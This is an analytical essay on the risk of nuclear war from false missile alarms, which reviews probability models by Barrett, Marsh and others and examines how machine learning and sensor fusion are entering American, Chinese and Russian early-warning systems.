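The tree has three kinds of alarm: one serious enough for a threat assessment conference; a lesser one, of the missile display kind, that staff fail to explain in time during a crisis; and a terrorist nuclear attack that looks like an attack by the other country. The third contributes little. An alarm leads to war only if officers take it to the president or the Russian equivalent and that leader decides to fire.

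For the lesser alarms, the authors need the chance that staff are still working on one when time runs out. They assume that the time staff take to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones increasingly rare. If the average is y minutes and the leader's decision time is w minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved is

e^(−w/y)

The most likely value of y is 3.5 minutes. The table applies the formula to the most likely decision times in a crisis, which come from Barrett and colleagues' appendix. (The percentages are an illustration, since the model itself draws both inputs from ranges.)

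| Apparent attack during a crisis | Decision time, minutes | Chance the alarm is unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, United States warned | 20.25 | 0.3% |
| Land-based missiles, Russia warned | 16 | 1% |
| Submarine missiles, United States warned | 3.25 | 40% |
| Submarine missiles, Russia warned | 0 | Almost 100% |

At the average American rate of 143 alarms a year, each country would have about eight during a three-week crisis. If half looked like submarine attacks, Russia alone would have about four that nobody explained in time. On these assumptions, unresolved alarms would be normal in a crisis, and avoiding war would depend on people not believing them.

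### Would a leader believe the alarm?

No leader has ever fired on a false alarm, so there is no observed rate to use. Barrett and colleagues instead treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, then update on the number of occasions, n, when a launch could have followed and did not. The result is a distribution,

f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

with an average of 1/(n + 2). In calm periods they count one such occasion, the Norwegian rocket alert of 1995, so the average chance of a launch is one in three. In a crisis they count none, and the average is one in two. These are very high figures for a decision to start a nuclear war. They come from the shortage of cases, and would be the same for any decision that people had faced once, or never, without taking the dangerous option.

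The model treats calm and crisis periods separately because they differ in many ways. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that leaders under tension may be more predisposed to launch, psychologically or strategically. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries wait for warnings from two kinds of sensor in calm periods but act on a warning from one in a crisis. They set the most likely chance of a crisis at 2 per cent a year, based on counting only the Cuban missile crisis in 50 years, with an upper limit of 6 per cent. They assume a crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days.

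They then ran the calculation 10,000 times, with inputs drawn from these ranges. They used two assumptions about calm periods because some analysts think no leader would believe a warning outside a crisis. The table gives the yearly probability of a launch and the effect of two changes they tested.

| | Launch possible in calm or crisis | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
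| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 per cent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if one country moves its submarines away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Median if both do | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if one country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Median if both do | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom. The means are well above the medians because a few combinations of pessimistic inputs give very high risks.

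Crises account for about half of the average risk in the first column, although the two countries would spend very little time in crisis. In the model, the average chance of a crisis is about 2.7 per cent a year and the average risk of a mistaken launch from crises is about 1 per cent a year, so roughly one crisis in three would end in a mistaken launch. Because the published figures are rounded, it could be one in two or one in five. This seems high, but the Cuban missile crisis is a single case and hardly enough to refute it.

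The estimated risk in calm periods depends little on how often alarms occur. Officers must first take a serious alarm to the leader. The same formula gives the estimated chance of this, where n is now the number of serious alarms so far. Suppose the two countries together have had x serious alarms a year for 37 years. The average chance that the next one reaches a leader is then 1/(37x + 2). Multiplied by x alarms a year, this gives about one in 37 a year for almost any realistic x, because more alarms also mean more evidence that alarms stop before reaching a leader. With a one-in-three chance that the leader fires, the risk of a launch is about 0.9 per cent a year.

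Barrett and colleagues report this effect themselves. When they lower the assumed alarm rates, the risk falls less than proportionally, so the calm estimate relies mainly on the length of time without a disaster and a guess about leaders. The formula is also meant for events that have effectively never happened, yet Barrett and colleagues treat the 1995 Norwegian rocket as an alarm that did reach a leader.

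### Two ways to lower the modelled risk

In the first option, one or both countries keep their missile submarines far enough from the other's coast that the missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The number of alarms does not change, but staff have more time to explain them. If both countries do this, and each believes the other has, the median falls by two-thirds in the first column and by nine-tenths in the second.

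The other option, from the Russian arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig, is to keep forces on lower alert part of the time without letting the other side know when. The authors assume that a false alarm during those periods cannot lead to a launch, so if both countries lower their alert half the time, the risk falls by about half almost by definition. The submarine result is more informative because it depends on how fast staff resolve alarms and how much time they have.

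### One alarm that lasts, or two at once

Models from the 1980s used much the same NORAD data but gave results that look incompatible. Marsh (1985) concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident as long as it waited for two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack had about a 50 per cent chance of occurring during a lengthy crisis.

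Marsh assumed that it was peacetime and that the president would order a launch only if satellites and radar both indicated an attack. A mistaken launch would then require a false alarm from each kind of sensor, with roughly matching launch points and targets. The two alarms would also have to overlap for the three minutes she allowed for carrying out a launch order. With a 30-minute missile flight, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first.

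Marsh treated the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms and set the rate at one a year. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance that another alarm follows within 27 minutes is 27/525,600, or about 0.00005. At one alarm a year, the average wait for two alarms that close together is about 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, the window is nine minutes and the average wait is about 58,400 years. Marsh considered these waits too short because her calculation includes pairs of alarms on the same kind of sensor, which would not satisfy the rule.

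The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the two alarms are independent, which is the weakest part of the argument. If, for example, one false alarm in a thousand had a common cause that put the same false attack on both sensors' displays, the average wait at one alarm a year would fall from 19,467 years to about 1,000. At one in a hundred, it would be about 100 years. The result depends almost entirely on how often a single error can affect both sensors, which Marsh did not estimate.

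The record she used gives reasons to doubt independence. Marsh writes that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases, but Hart and Goldwater list causes for four of them, and two do not fit her account. In October 1979 the radar itself reported a launch, and in March 1980 the missiles were real. Alarms also do not always arrive at random. NORAD had a second alarm three days after the one on 3 June 1980 because engineers were trying to reproduce the first. If alarms came at random, at an average rate of one a year, the chance of another within three days would be less than 1 per cent.

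Marsh's figures imply a much higher risk if the president does not wait for the second sensor, because a single false alarm could then lead to a launch. She estimated that launch on warning would put the president "in the 'hot' seat nearly once per year" and called the policy high-risk.

Wallace and colleagues examined the case of a single alarm that lasts longer than the time available for a decision, so no second alarm has to coincide with it. They found that short-flight missiles would leave almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack, unless a government adopted launch on warning. They also saw evidence that both superpowers expected a serious crisis to force them into that policy.

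Marsh objected that an earlier simulation by Sennott and Crissey, who also co-wrote the 1986 model, counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, which gave dozens and later hundreds a year instead of about one. Her objection is fair for peacetime, because staff handled nearly all of these conferences without calling in anyone senior. It is less convincing for a crisis, when an unexplained signal might worry people who would otherwise ignore it.

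Her other objection was that Sennott and Crissey treated retaliation as automatic once an alarm had lasted too long, when a person would have to order it. The 50 per cent in the 1986 model is likewise the chance of a sufficiently severe alarm, and a leader could still refuse to fire. It also applies only if a long crisis happens, and Barrett and colleagues point out that the model doesn't estimate how likely that is. If the yearly chance of such a crisis were 2 per cent, for example, the yearly chance of a sufficiently severe alarm during one would be 1 per cent, before accounting for a leader's decision whether to fire.

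The models contradict each other less than their headline results suggest. Marsh's long waiting times apply to a calm period with two independent sensors, while the roughly even odds apply to a crisis in which one sensor is enough. Whether governments would drop the requirement for a second sensor under pressure is still disputed.

### What can the absence of a launch prove?

The absence of a launch after several serious false alarms does not prove that the safeguards work. The five best-known alarms occurred in 1960, November 1979, June 1980, 1983 and 1995. If each had the same independent chance p of ending in a launch, the chance that none would do so is (1 − p)⁵, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 45 per cent. The five safe outcomes therefore give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 45 per cent on the risk per alarm, though few people would put the risk that high.

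The general formula for the bound, after n trials without a launch, is

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound on the chance that a false alarm ends in a launch depends heavily on which alarms are counted. If only alarms that reached a leader count, the 1995 alert may be the only known case, and the bound is 95 per cent, which is too high to be useful. If all 999 conferences on possible threats count, the bound falls to 0.3 per cent for each. But at 143 conferences a year, a risk of 0.3 per cent each would still mean a launch every two or three years on average. Counting smaller alarms lowers the bound for each alarm but adds no information about the yearly risk.

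The risk of a launch is easier to bound per year than per false alarm. Barrett and colleagues count 37 years, from 1975 to 2012, without an inadvertent war, which gives an upper bound of 8 per cent a year. Their mean estimate of 2 per cent is below that bound, but so is almost any estimate that someone might seriously propose. They more or less concede this when they say that many readers will find 8 per cent too high to be a useful check. Ruling out a risk of 1 per cent a year at the same level of confidence would take about 300 years without a launch.

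The calculation also treats the alarms as repeats of one experiment, although they happened in different countries with different equipment. Engineers corrected some of the faults afterwards, which could make the present risk lower than the record suggests. However, Barrett and colleagues found no case of a false alarm reaching a leader during a Soviet-American or Russian-American crisis, so there is no evidence about the situation that worries modellers most.

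### Are the inputs only guesses?

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their model of how false alarms could lead to a launch relies on uncertain assumptions, including that Russian warning systems behave like American ones and that alarm rates have not changed much since 1983. Some inputs probably make the estimated risk too high, such as the chance of a crisis, which is based mostly on the Cold War. The model also leaves out many ways the system could fail, which would make the estimate too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

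The authors reply that readers should give less weight to particular values than to the ranges and overall trends. An explicit model also lets a critic replace any input and see what changes. In their tests, the uncertainties that mattered most included the decision times, the number of serious alarms, the share of apparent attacks that come from submarines, and the chance that a leader fires.

This is a good defence of the comparisons. In the crisis-only version, the guess about leaders affects the risk both before and after the submarines move, so it largely cancels out in the comparison. It is a much weaker defence of the yearly probability, because that guess multiplies the whole estimate. The 90 per cent range shows only how the result varies within the paper's assumptions, which could themselves be wrong.

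Barrett and colleagues also compare their median of 0.9 per cent with an earlier estimate by Martin Hellman, an engineer who has long argued for applying risk analysis to nuclear war. He put the risk from all causes at around 1 per cent a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis probability from him. His figure is also meant to include deliberate war and every other route, so if both estimates were right, those other routes would account for almost none of the risk.

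Other published figures can seem further apart than they are because they cover different periods. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayesian reasoning to put the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50 per cent, counting crises, accidents and conventional wars that escalate. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year gives about 48 per cent over the same period. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that "the probability of a nuclear war" is meaningless without a stated period.

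One of the model's weaker assumptions is that the time taken to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution. Under this assumption, an alarm that has puzzled staff for ten minutes is as likely to be resolved in the next minute as one that has just appeared. Real alarms may not follow this pattern, since those still open after ten minutes are presumably the hard ones. If so, the 0.3 per cent figure for land-based missiles could be much too low. Barrett and colleagues say the assumption could be tested with more data. NORAD could do this without new research if it has kept the start and end times of its conferences.

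## Which parts of early warning are being automated now?

Computers have helped to detect and track missiles for decades, using rules that engineers wrote in advance. Developers are now adding machine learning, in which software derives its rules from recorded examples. It is hard to tell how far this has reached nuclear early warning. American officials and companies publish a lot about their programmes, but much of it is promotional. Evidence about China comes mostly from research papers and military textbooks, and evidence about Russia mostly from former insiders. The table gives the public evidence for each of the five tasks.

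| Task | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automated for decades | Satellites and radars in service; little public detail on software | Satellites and radars in service; little public detail on software |
| Classification | Machine-learning filter for false tracks passed a trial; use in service unconfirmed | Published research on suppressing false alarms | Little public evidence |
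| Sensor fusion | New ground system partly in service; planned for the main strategic warning squadron by early 2027 | Published research; use in service only inferred | Little public evidence |
| Estimating intention | Prediction software under military contract; no public link to attack assessment | Little public evidence | Little public evidence |
| Ordering a launch | People only | Probably people only | People, with a partly automatic backup, Perimetr |

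### Removing false missile tracks

The best-documented American use of machine learning in early warning is a program for sorting false missile tracks from real ones. A track is a series of detections that a computer has joined into the path of one object, and it is false if no missile produced it. In a Space Force article, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, Sodders (2023) writes that staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These "false alarms" are false tracks, and few of them can have looked like an attack on the United States. The real events presumably include test launches and missiles fired in other countries' wars.

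Together, the two figures imply only about five real missiles a month. But NORAD says it detects ballistic missile launches every day, so the figures probably count different things, perhaps at different stages of processing.

The defence company Northrop Grumman developed software for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main American constellation of warning satellites. The software learns from archived tracks known to be real or false, then uses dozens of features of each new track, such as speed and altitude, to estimate whether the track is real. This automates classification without replacing the existing processing software.

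In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the software cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding a real event. The *Ground Systems* page on Northrop Grumman's website puts the reduction at 70 per cent and calls the project a "concept", so it may describe an earlier version.

The program lost no real events in the trial, but this is limited evidence because the trial may have included few real tracks. If the mix was the same as Sodders gives for normal operations, only about 83 were real. A program that loses none of 83 could still, at 95 per cent confidence, have a true loss rate of up to 3.5 per cent. A larger share of real tracks would make the result stronger, but Sodders does not give the split for the trial.

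Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software rejects. Sodders says the aim is to reduce the number of false events that operators see. John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, in 2024 that the software would mark doubtful tracks but still show them to operators. If the software hides tracks, nobody can correct a mistaken rejection, and a real missile could go unreported. Labelling them instead lets operators overrule the software but still leaves them thousands of tracks to look at.

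The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by March 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also reported that operational use would start in 2025. No public announcement seems to confirm that it did. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), written that November, still describes the software as something that could help operators "if successful". The software may be in use by now, but the public evidence covers only the trial.

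### One ground system for many sensors

Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites in the infrared system that Marsh's 1985 timings were based on. SBIRS is still operating, and the Space Force is adding satellites in lower orbits, which are closer to their targets and can follow a missile for longer.

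These will produce far more data than the old ground system can handle. Its replacement is FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* describes it as a central system for processing data that separate systems used to handle. FORGE already takes in data from several kinds of satellite, and the Space Force plans to add ground-based radars so that operators can match a satellite detection to a radar track. FORGE would then combine satellite and radar evidence, which dual phenomenology requires to be separate.

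Space Operations Command, which runs the Space Force's warning units, announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado had accepted FORGE's second delivery on 23 September 2025. Sodders says FORGE's early use is to support a centre that follows regional missile events. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which has the round-the-clock national warning mission, is due to get FORGE by early 2027.

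The role of machine learning in FORGE is less clear. SciTec, the company developing FORGE's data-processing software, says it uses AI and machine learning to process data "across all orbits in real time", but does not say for which task. The software might use them to remove noise from images, where an error could be minor, or to decide whether a track is a missile, where an error could change the attack assessment.

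Colonel Robert Davis, who was responsible for acquiring the satellites, said at a 2025 panel that the satellite networks were mostly independent by design and that integration happened on the ground (*Missile Warning and Tracking for Next-Gen Threats*, Air & Space Forces Association transcript, 2025). This design protects against a fault in one network but not against a fault in the ground system, which is roughly where the errors of November 1979 and June 1980 began.

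Colonel Alexander Rasmussen of the Space Development Agency, which buys the satellites in the lowest orbits, said that troops would know where a threat was, and that whether a satellite or a radar had found it "almost doesn't matter". That is reasonable for troops who need to take cover or fire an interceptor, but the difference matters a great deal for nuclear attack assessment, because dual phenomenology depends on knowing which kind of sensor detected the threat.

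An internal Space Force report from January 2026, described in The Straits Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*, criticised a strategy for the low-orbit satellites that put delivery ahead of "assured performance". It warned of a high probability that critical defects would be discovered only in orbit, where 42 of a planned 154 satellites already were. The Thule radar and the Oko satellites both gave false alarms when they were new, so it is unwise to rely heavily on a new system. The Space Development Agency did pause launches in 2025, partly to apply lessons from the first satellites.

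### The Defense Innovation Unit's request

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, invited companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times, the system should combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports to produce alerts with confidence scores. Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two.

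The alerts could go to an analyst who handles each one, a person who supervises and can step in, or an automated process. The unit also wants direct links so that other machines can receive the results and "drive automated command-and-control" work.

None of this shows that the software would be used in nuclear attack assessment. The request covers space and missile threats in general, and most of it would suit conventional missile defence, where operators must decide quickly which incoming missiles to use scarce interceptors against. It is also only a request for proposals, due by 24 September, so there is no product yet to judge.

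It does show what the Pentagon would like such software to do, and some of that would matter if a nuclear warning centre adopted it. The most important part is the inclusion of intelligence reports, because a single confidence score could then mix evidence that a missile is flying with a judgement about what the adversary plans to do. Bruce Blair claimed that NORAD accepted strategic intelligence as one of the two indications needed for high confidence. A combined score could build that practice into the software, and an officer who saw only "90 per cent" would not know how much of it came from sensors.

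The five-second limit would save less time than it appears to. Most of the delay in Marsh's timings is the wait for the warheads to come into a radar's view, which faster software cannot shorten.

The required data rate is also modest. Apart from bursts of up to five gigabytes, the system must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream. That suggests it would mostly receive reports and selected data that other systems had already processed. If so, it would inherit their mistakes.

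Plans like this can sound more advanced as people repeat them. *The Guardian's Edge*, Space Systems Command's article on how the Space Force intends to use AI, says examples "could include" a tool that helps warning crews identify a missile's type. Edwards (2026) summarises the same plan in *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* but drops the "could", so a reader might think the tool exists.

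### What Strategic Command has said

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, openly supports using AI. Its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use it to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with people keeping authority. In 2026 his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI integration alongside new nuclear weapons and a modernised command system, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. Neither statement identifies a warning task that software has taken over.

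Other descriptions seem to conflict with these. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (January 2025) called nuclear command and control the one area that had remained off-limits to the military's AI experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the article that quotes Cotton's testimony, Jack Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Shanahan is a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so his view carries some weight. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) holds that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise.

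Much of the disagreement is about where nuclear command begins. Shanahan thinks it "all but certain" that AI will enter neighbouring systems, such as intelligence and surveillance sensors, and that leaders may not know it has shaped what they are told. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts intelligence analysis and decision support as part of the problem, but does not name a warning system that uses AI. A filter for false tracks could be counted as inside or outside nuclear command, because it has no connection to weapons but could affect whether a missile appears on a warning officer's screen.

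### Predicting an attack before launch

Companies also sell software that estimates a rival's intentions, the early-warning task that relies least directly on sensor data. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes Rhombus Power, an American firm with a $200 million Air Force contract for strategic decision-making software. Retired general Stanley McChrystal, who advises the firm, wrote that it had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than American national security agencies did. Its software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate.

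That is 78 per cent, but the figure means little unless we know what the software predicted. Someone who predicted every day that no war would start would be right much more often. The firm also says it helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases looked like nuclear escalation but wasn't. If true, this is a good example of software preventing a mistake about a country's intentions. But this is the company's own account, and there is no public evidence that the software contributes to NORAD's attack assessments.

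### China's early-warning counterstrike

Analysts use the term early-warning counterstrike for China's form of launch on warning. According to Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military assessed that the country was using infrared satellites and several large radars to make this possible. China therefore has both kinds of sensor that dual phenomenology needs. It is not publicly known whether China requires both to indicate an attack before it launches.

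Richter and Tom, two students at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in April 2026 that it probably does not. They think China prefers technical fixes for false alarms because extra checks would slow its response. Their technical evidence comes from published Chinese research, much of it by people linked to the armed forces.

Some of this research aims to suppress false alarms. One group proposed combining several radar scans within a "prediction gate", the area where the next scan should find an object if it is real. Random noise is unlikely to appear in the right place several times in a row, so this method removes many false detections. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites.

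Other researchers work on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. Staff linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang designed a system that uses it to recognise ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Richter and Tom worry that officers in a hurry would accept a high-confidence result from the combined data in place of two separate confirmations, and would find it harder to trace that result back to each sensor.

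Richter and Tom also find signs that the Chinese military values speed over caution. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed attacks, while American military analysts worried more about false alarms. More recently, a director at a missile-force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. But in 2021, an expert in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China has an automated retaliation system.

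This is indirect evidence about what Chinese warning officers do. Engineers publish papers on data fusion because it is a useful technical problem, and few governments publish their rules for nuclear launch. Similar evidence would be misleading about the United States. Someone who read only about FORGE and the Defense Innovation Unit's request might conclude that Americans had given up dual phenomenology, though nothing public shows that they have.

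Richter and Tom's conclusion is more cautious than their summary, since they concede that outsiders cannot judge China's requirements with high confidence. They say that evidence that China keeps a separate assessment for each kind of sensor and treats the fused result as advice, for example, would change their minds. Their argument does not establish that the second check is missing, but it is a good reason to ask Chinese officials about it.

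### Russia and Perimetr

Russia has replaced Oko with newer infrared satellites called Tundra, which it began launching in 2015. It has also built a chain of Voronezh radars around its territory. Like the United States and China, it has the sensors for dual phenomenology, although it is unclear how many of its satellites work at once. Little is public about the software that turns sensor data into an assessment. Shanahan's finding also covers Russia, but the lack of evidence is less informative there because Russia publishes so little.

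The Soviet Union brought Perimetr into service in the mid-1980s to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. Western knowledge of it comes largely from Bruce Blair, who described it publicly in 1993, and from former Soviet officers such as Valery Yarynich. In their accounts, leaders would first have to activate the system in a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether communications with the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, authority would pass to a few officers in a protected bunker. They could launch rockets that would broadcast orders in flight to the surviving nuclear forces.

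In these accounts, people take the last step in a Perimetr launch, although the system's popular name, "Dead Hand," suggests a machine that launches by itself. Perimetr also differs from early warning systems because it detects explosions, not incoming missiles. A false satellite report like the one in 1983 would not have met its conditions. A nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb might meet one of them, but the system would also have to be active and communications would have to fail at the same time.

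Yarynich argued that Perimetr made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. This is plausible as long as the leader trusts the system and the officers in the bunker are not misled.

The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimetr was still on duty. Its present design is not public, so outsiders do not know whether it now takes data from the warning satellites and radars, or whether officers still make the final decision. Linking it to the warning system could expose it to false alarms that it avoids by relying on explosions, and removing the officers would leave nobody to question those alarms.

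## Does automation raise or lower the rate of false alarms?

Automation could raise or lower the rate of false alarms. Machine learning will probably remove many of the routine false alarms that warning staff now handle, because these have familiar causes and the armed forces have large archives of them. It is much less certain to prevent the rare false alarm that reaches a leader during a crisis, and no government seems to have published the error rates that would settle the question.

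It is hard to tell whether automation raises or lowers the rate of false alarms, partly because a new system may change four things at once. It can tell missiles from harmless events more accurately, come with a new alarm threshold, examine many more events than people could, and shorten the time staff need to clear an alarm. An improvement in one of these can hide a loss in another.

### Better detection or a different threshold?

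Warning software could score every event by how closely it resembles an attack and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Harmless events and attacks would each produce a range of scores. If those ranges overlap, any threshold will cause some false alarms or miss some attacks.

Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If its scores with and without an attack form bell curves of equal width, the averages of the two curves are 5.4 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures a curve's width). Raising the threshold until false alarms fall to one day in 10,000 makes the detector miss 4.5 per cent of attacks instead of 1 per cent. A better classifier could reduce false alarms by the same amount and still miss only 1 per cent of attacks, but its averages would have to be 6.0 standard deviations apart.

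Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alarms but makes a warning system more likely to miss a real attack, so a claim to have reduced false alarms means little without the number of missed attacks.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) examines a mild version of the problem, in which satellite operators must decide whether to dodge another object. Dozens of close approaches happen every day in low orbit, but the paper counts only one collision, in 2009, as a missed detection. Operators who tried to avoid every conceivable collision could face hundreds of false alarms a year, each of which would use fuel and working time, so they can accept a small risk of a miss instead. In nuclear warning, a missed attack and a believed false alarm could both be catastrophic, so there is no minor error to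 prefer.

The American military deliberately accepts more false alarms when warning regional forces. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, describes this doctrine of "assured" warning, which risks false warnings to gain time. That is sensible for troops who can take shelter and come out again, but the same threshold would be dangerous in a system that advises a president on whether to launch missiles. Software that serves both users therefore needs to keep their alarms separate.

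### More events and faster answers

A very low error rate can still produce many false alarms if the software makes enough decisions. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) models an infrared detector with a false-alarm probability of one in a million. At that setting, a satellite in geostationary orbit would be almost certain to detect an intercontinental missile's plume, which would be about 780,000 times stronger than the sensor's noise. But if the sensor made one such decision a second, it would give a false alarm about every 12 days. If it made a million decisions a second, perhaps one for each pixel, it would give one every second. (The decision rates are an illustration.)

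Engineers who monitor machinery have the same problem. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers 100,000 channels of data, each tested once a second, or 8.64 billion tests a day. Limiting false alerts to one every ten days would require a false alert rate of no more than about one in 86 billion tests. Such a strict threshold can hide faults that develop slowly. The paper proposes building up evidence in stages, for example by checking whether a signal persists and how fast it changes. Missile warning systems do something similar when they combine separate detections into a track.

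These calculations cover only random noise. The sunlight that misled the Soviet satellite system in 1983 was a real signal, so a stricter test for noise would not have removed it. Because a missile plume is so far above the noise, detecting it is easier than distinguishing it from the other bright things a satellite can see.

Space Systems Command also expects new satellites and more events around the world to produce more missile tracks, both real and false. In its trial, a machine-learning filter cut false tracks by 80 per cent. The same cut would reduce the 1,200 false alarms that Reim reports for each real launch to 240. But if the number of false tracks before filtering grew fivefold, a filter that worked as well as it did in the trial would leave staff with as many to deal with as they had without it.

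Faster software would not change how often false alarms occur, but it could make them less dangerous. In Barrett and colleagues' model, staff take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm. Halving that time would cut the chance that an apparent submarine attack on the United States was still unexplained at the deadline from 40 per cent to 16 per cent. Faster resolution would not help Russia, where the most likely decision time for such an attack is zero. Halving the average is optimistic, because staff must still wait for radar.

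Another way to gain time is to warn leaders sooner. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes a case in which a satellite detects a launch from a site where analysts have already observed preparations. The warning could go out before a second sensor confirmed it, and staff could correct it later. Leaders would have the most time to decide, but they would also receive false alarms that staff now screen out.

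### How likely is an alarm to be true?

The chance that an alarm is true depends partly on the base rate, which is how probable an attack was before the alarm sounded. If b is the base rate, d is the chance that the detector catches an attack, and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, then

P(attack, given an alarm) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The table applies this formula to the detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks. The base rates are invented for illustration, since nobody knows the real ones.

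| Chance of an attack that day | False alarm on 1 day in 1,000 | False alarm on 1 day in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Alarm is right about 0.1% of the time | About 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 50% | About 91% |

The 50 per cent figure is easier to see with whole numbers. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a million days would include 1,000 attacks, and the detector would catch 990 of them. It would also raise 999 false alarms on the other 999,000 days. Any given alarm would therefore have a roughly even chance of being real, even though the detector is right on 99.9 per cent of days without an attack.

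The better detector would produce only about 100 false alarms in those million days, but each would be more believable. A leader who would fire only if at least 90 per cent sure of an attack would ignore every alarm from the first detector and act on every alarm from the second. The improvement would therefore raise the rate of mistaken launches during the crisis from zero to about one per 10,000 days.

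A tenfold cut in false alarms therefore does not necessarily bring a tenfold cut in the risk of a mistaken war. That doesn't justify keeping bad detectors, because the same leader would also have ignored 990 real attacks under the old system, and a leader who fired on any alarm would make a tenth as many mistakes under the new one.

The greater danger is a wrong estimate of the base rate. Suppose that leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack at one in 1,000 when it is really one in a million. They will then judge an alarm from the better detector 91 per cent likely to be true, when the right figure is about 1 per cent. Better sensors cannot correct an exaggerated fear of attack. Hruby and Miller raise the possibility that software that estimates a rival's intentions could cause such a fear if its training data contain a mistaken view of that rival.

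### Two sensors that share a mistake

Dual phenomenology is meant to protect against false alarms from only one kind of sensor. If two independent sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, both will do so on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of each sensor's false alarms are common-cause errors, in which one fault or event misleads both. The chance that both are wrong on the same day becomes

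0.00001 + 0.00099² ≈ 0.000011

That is about one day in 91,000, or once in 250 years. Almost all of these joint errors come from the small shared part. The 1 per cent is illustrative, because no public source seems to give a measured figure. The example also understates the problem, because two unrelated alarms on the same day might be hours apart and point to different places, whereas a shared fault could produce matching alarms.

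Machine learning could make each sensor much more accurate with little effect on how often both are wrong together. If it cut each sensor's false alarms tenfold, to one day in 10,000, but did not reduce the shared ones, both sensors would still be wrong together on about one day in 100,000, only 9 per cent less often than before.

Richter and Tom note that sensor fusion can reduce the effect of errors in one sensor and keep working if a sensor fails. It might also find an attack that neither sensor could identify alone, by adding two weak signals. But it is hard to decide how much weight to give the second signal. With a base rate of one in a million, a program that treated the two sensors as independent would calculate that a double alarm had about a 50 per cent chance of being true. If 1 per cent of the sensors' false alarms had a shared cause, the correct figure would be 8 per cent. Someone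 who saw only the combined score could not notice the mistake.

Shared software can also introduce new common-cause errors. A warning centre might use separate classifiers for infrared and radar data, but if the same engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks, a wrong assumption in the simulation could cause errors in both. A faulty update could do the same.

McDonnell and colleagues describe errors that spread from one program to another. In one example, software that monitors a rival's nuclear forces gives too much weight to routine movements, then passes its result to a second program that prepares warnings for leaders. In another, an early-warning program classifies lost contact with several sensors as a likely attack, so one communications fault could look like the destruction of many sites.

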